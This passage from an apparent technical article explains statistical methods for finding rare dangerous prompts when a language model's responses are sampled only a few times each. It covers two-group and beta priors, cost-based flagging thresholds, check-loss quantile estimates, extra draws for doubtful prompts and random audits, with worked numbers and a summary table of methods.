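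If every prompt has the same number of draws, a better ranking method may not change the list. Lin, Louis and colleagues, in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, cite a result that raw estimates, posterior means and most other criteria produce the same ranking when the posterior distributions are stochastically ordered. Stochastically ordered means that, for any two prompts, the same one is more likely to exceed a threshold, wherever it is set. The paper also develops loss functions that penalise mistakes about which units belong in, say, the worst 10%.

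### When to flag a prompt

Let q be the posterior probability that a prompt is dangerous. If the operator flags it, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − q)C_false. If the operator doesn't, the expected cost of a miss is q·C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when q·C_miss is larger than (1 − q)C_false, or

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is where the earlier threshold of 1/21, or 0.048, comes from, for a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm.

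Under the two-group prior, the prompt with two failures has q = 0.24, well above this threshold. Under the single beta prior, the probability that its failure rate exceeds 20% is only about 0.002, so the operator wouldn't flag it unless a miss were roughly 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Only prompts with at least five failures in eight exceed the threshold under the beta prior, and a prompt that fails 40% of the time has that many failures only 17% of the time.

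With the beta prior, the decision also depends on the operator's threshold for danger. If the threshold is 10% instead of 20%, the probability is about 0.10 and the operator flags the prompt after all. With the two-group prior, the probability is 0.24 for any threshold between 0.5% and 40%.

The choice of prior also affects how many outliers are flagged in real data. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to multiple testing in disease mapping* analyses lung cancer deaths among men in Tuscany with two models that each include a group of areas with normal risk. Both models flagged an area when the probability that its risk differed from normal was above 90%. One flagged seven areas, and the other, which also smoothed between neighbours, flagged nineteen.

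The operator can also change the estimate instead of the threshold. *Efficient Empirical Bayes Prediction Under Check Loss Using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (Mukherjee, Brown and Rusmevichientong, 2015) studies a loss of b for each unit of underestimation and h for each unit of overestimation. Its main example is a shop that loses more from running out of stock than from unsold stock. The best prediction under this loss is the b/(b + h) quantile of the predictive distribution. If b is 20 times h, this is the 95.2nd percentile.

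In the normal example, the 95.2nd percentile of the posterior is 0.59 above the posterior mean. A prompt observed 2.0 above the common mean therefore gets an estimate of 1.59 instead of 1.0, which exceeds a limit of 1.5. Prompts with fewer draws get a larger addition because their values are more uncertain. Mukherjee and colleagues also choose the shrinkage weight to suit the unequal penalties rather than to minimize squared error. Their proof requires about 11 or more past observations per unit, although their simulations suggest that fewer may be enough.

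Weighting errors unequally can't correct for a poor prior here either. For the prompt with two failures, the 95.2nd percentile is 40% under the two-group prior and 12% under the beta prior.

That percentile is also the upper end of a pooled interval, whose coverage can depend on the true value. Casella and Hwang (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures* that Bayesian 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior, so if coverage is above 95% for some true values, it must be below 95% for others. For a group selected because it looked extreme, Hoff and Tokdar's intervals come closer to the stated coverage over a range of plausible values, but they are wider.

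### More draws for doubtful prompts

When the prior leaves it unclear whether a prompt is dangerous, sampling more responses can settle the question. The odds that the prompt with two failures in eight is dangerous are 308 to 999. Each further failure multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.005 = 80, and each clean draw multiplies them by 0.60/0.995 = 0.60. One more failure on the next draw would raise the probability of danger from 24% to 96%, while seven clean draws in a row would reduce it to 0.9%. A dangerous prompt would produce seven clean draws in a row only 2.8% of the time.

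Of the 10,000 prompts, about nine have two failures. The operator should need about 60 more labels in total to sample each of these nine until its probability of danger is below 1% or above 90%. That probability is already at least 97% for prompts with three or more failures and about 0.2% for those with one, so sampling them further is less useful.

Seven draws are enough only because 40% and 0.5% are so far apart. If dangerous prompts failed 10% of the time, a prompt with two failures would need 31 clean draws to reach the same level of safety.

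The same approach can save labels from the start. Suppose the operator knows the two-group prior and flags prompts with a probability of danger above 0.048:

| Sampling plan | Labels | Dangerous prompts found (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 draws for each prompt | 40,000 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 draws for each prompt | 80,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 16 draws for each prompt | 160,000 | 10 | Under 1 |
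| 4 draws each, then 12 more after any failure | About 42,500 | 9 | Under 1 |

The last plan does about as well as eight draws for every prompt, with roughly half the labels. It still needs the four initial draws for every prompt, because the estimate for a prompt with no draws is just the model's prediction for similar prompts. Optstop's safeguard for very low success rates doesn't guarantee this minimum.

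The trigger for extra draws should also depend partly on the prompt's own results. With the single beta prior, the pooled probability would never trigger extra draws for the prompt with two failures. If the operator instead draws 20 more responses for every prompt with at least two failures, a dangerous prompt would typically have about ten failures in 28 responses. Even the beta prior then gives about a 22% probability that its failure rate is above 20%, so the operator flags it. The extra draws would take about 320 labels for 16 prompts, but if ordinary prompts failed 5% of the time, about 580 prompts would qualify and the total would rise to about 11,600.

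Of the ten dangerous prompts, about one would have fewer than two failures in eight draws and escape notice. A thorough audit of 300 randomly chosen prompts would include that prompt only 3% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all prompts are dangerous ones that were missed, which could still mean almost 100 prompts. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires auditing about 3,000 prompts. But a random audit doesn't depend on the model, so it can reveal a whole kind of danger missing from the prior. It also provides an unbiased average when the rest of the data come mostly from suspicious prompts.

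Calibration checks need fewer labels if the operator groups prompts by predicted risk as well as by topic or number of draws, the kind of grouping that exposed the error in the hospital ratings. Each of the nine prompts with two failures has a predicted 24% chance of being dangerous, so about two of the nine should be. If further draws show that seven are dangerous, the prior gives too little weight to danger.

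### What each method protects against

| Method | Protects against | Main weakness | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target based on class, region or regression | Kinds of prompt that fail more often | A prompt unlike others in its class | Language models, hospitals |
| Mixture or nonparametric prior | A small dangerous group hidden by the majority | Groups too rare to appear in the data | Language models (mixtures), biomarkers |
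| Limited translation | A very large error for one unusual prompt | Keeps some of the bad luck in ordinary prompts | Baseball, simulations |
| Constrained and triple-goal estimates | A wrong count of prompts above a threshold | Can list the wrong prompts | Epidemiology |
| Cost-based flagging | Treating a miss like a false alarm | Fails if the prior is wrong | Similar probability rules on disease maps |
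| Quantile under unequal costs | Underestimates | Fails if the prior is wrong | Simulations, stock planning |
| Minimum and extra draws | Too little data on a prompt | Expensive when failures are rare | Language models, for rewards and average scores |
| Random audits and group checks | Errors shared by many prompts | Usually miss a single bad prompt | Hospitals (group checks) |

The tests on language models, including those by Fogliato et al. and Verine et al., mostly measured average errors or results for whole datasets, not how well methods detect outlying prompts. A direct test would mix a few prompts with known high failure rates into thousands of ordinary ones and count how many each method finds from four or eight draws per prompt.
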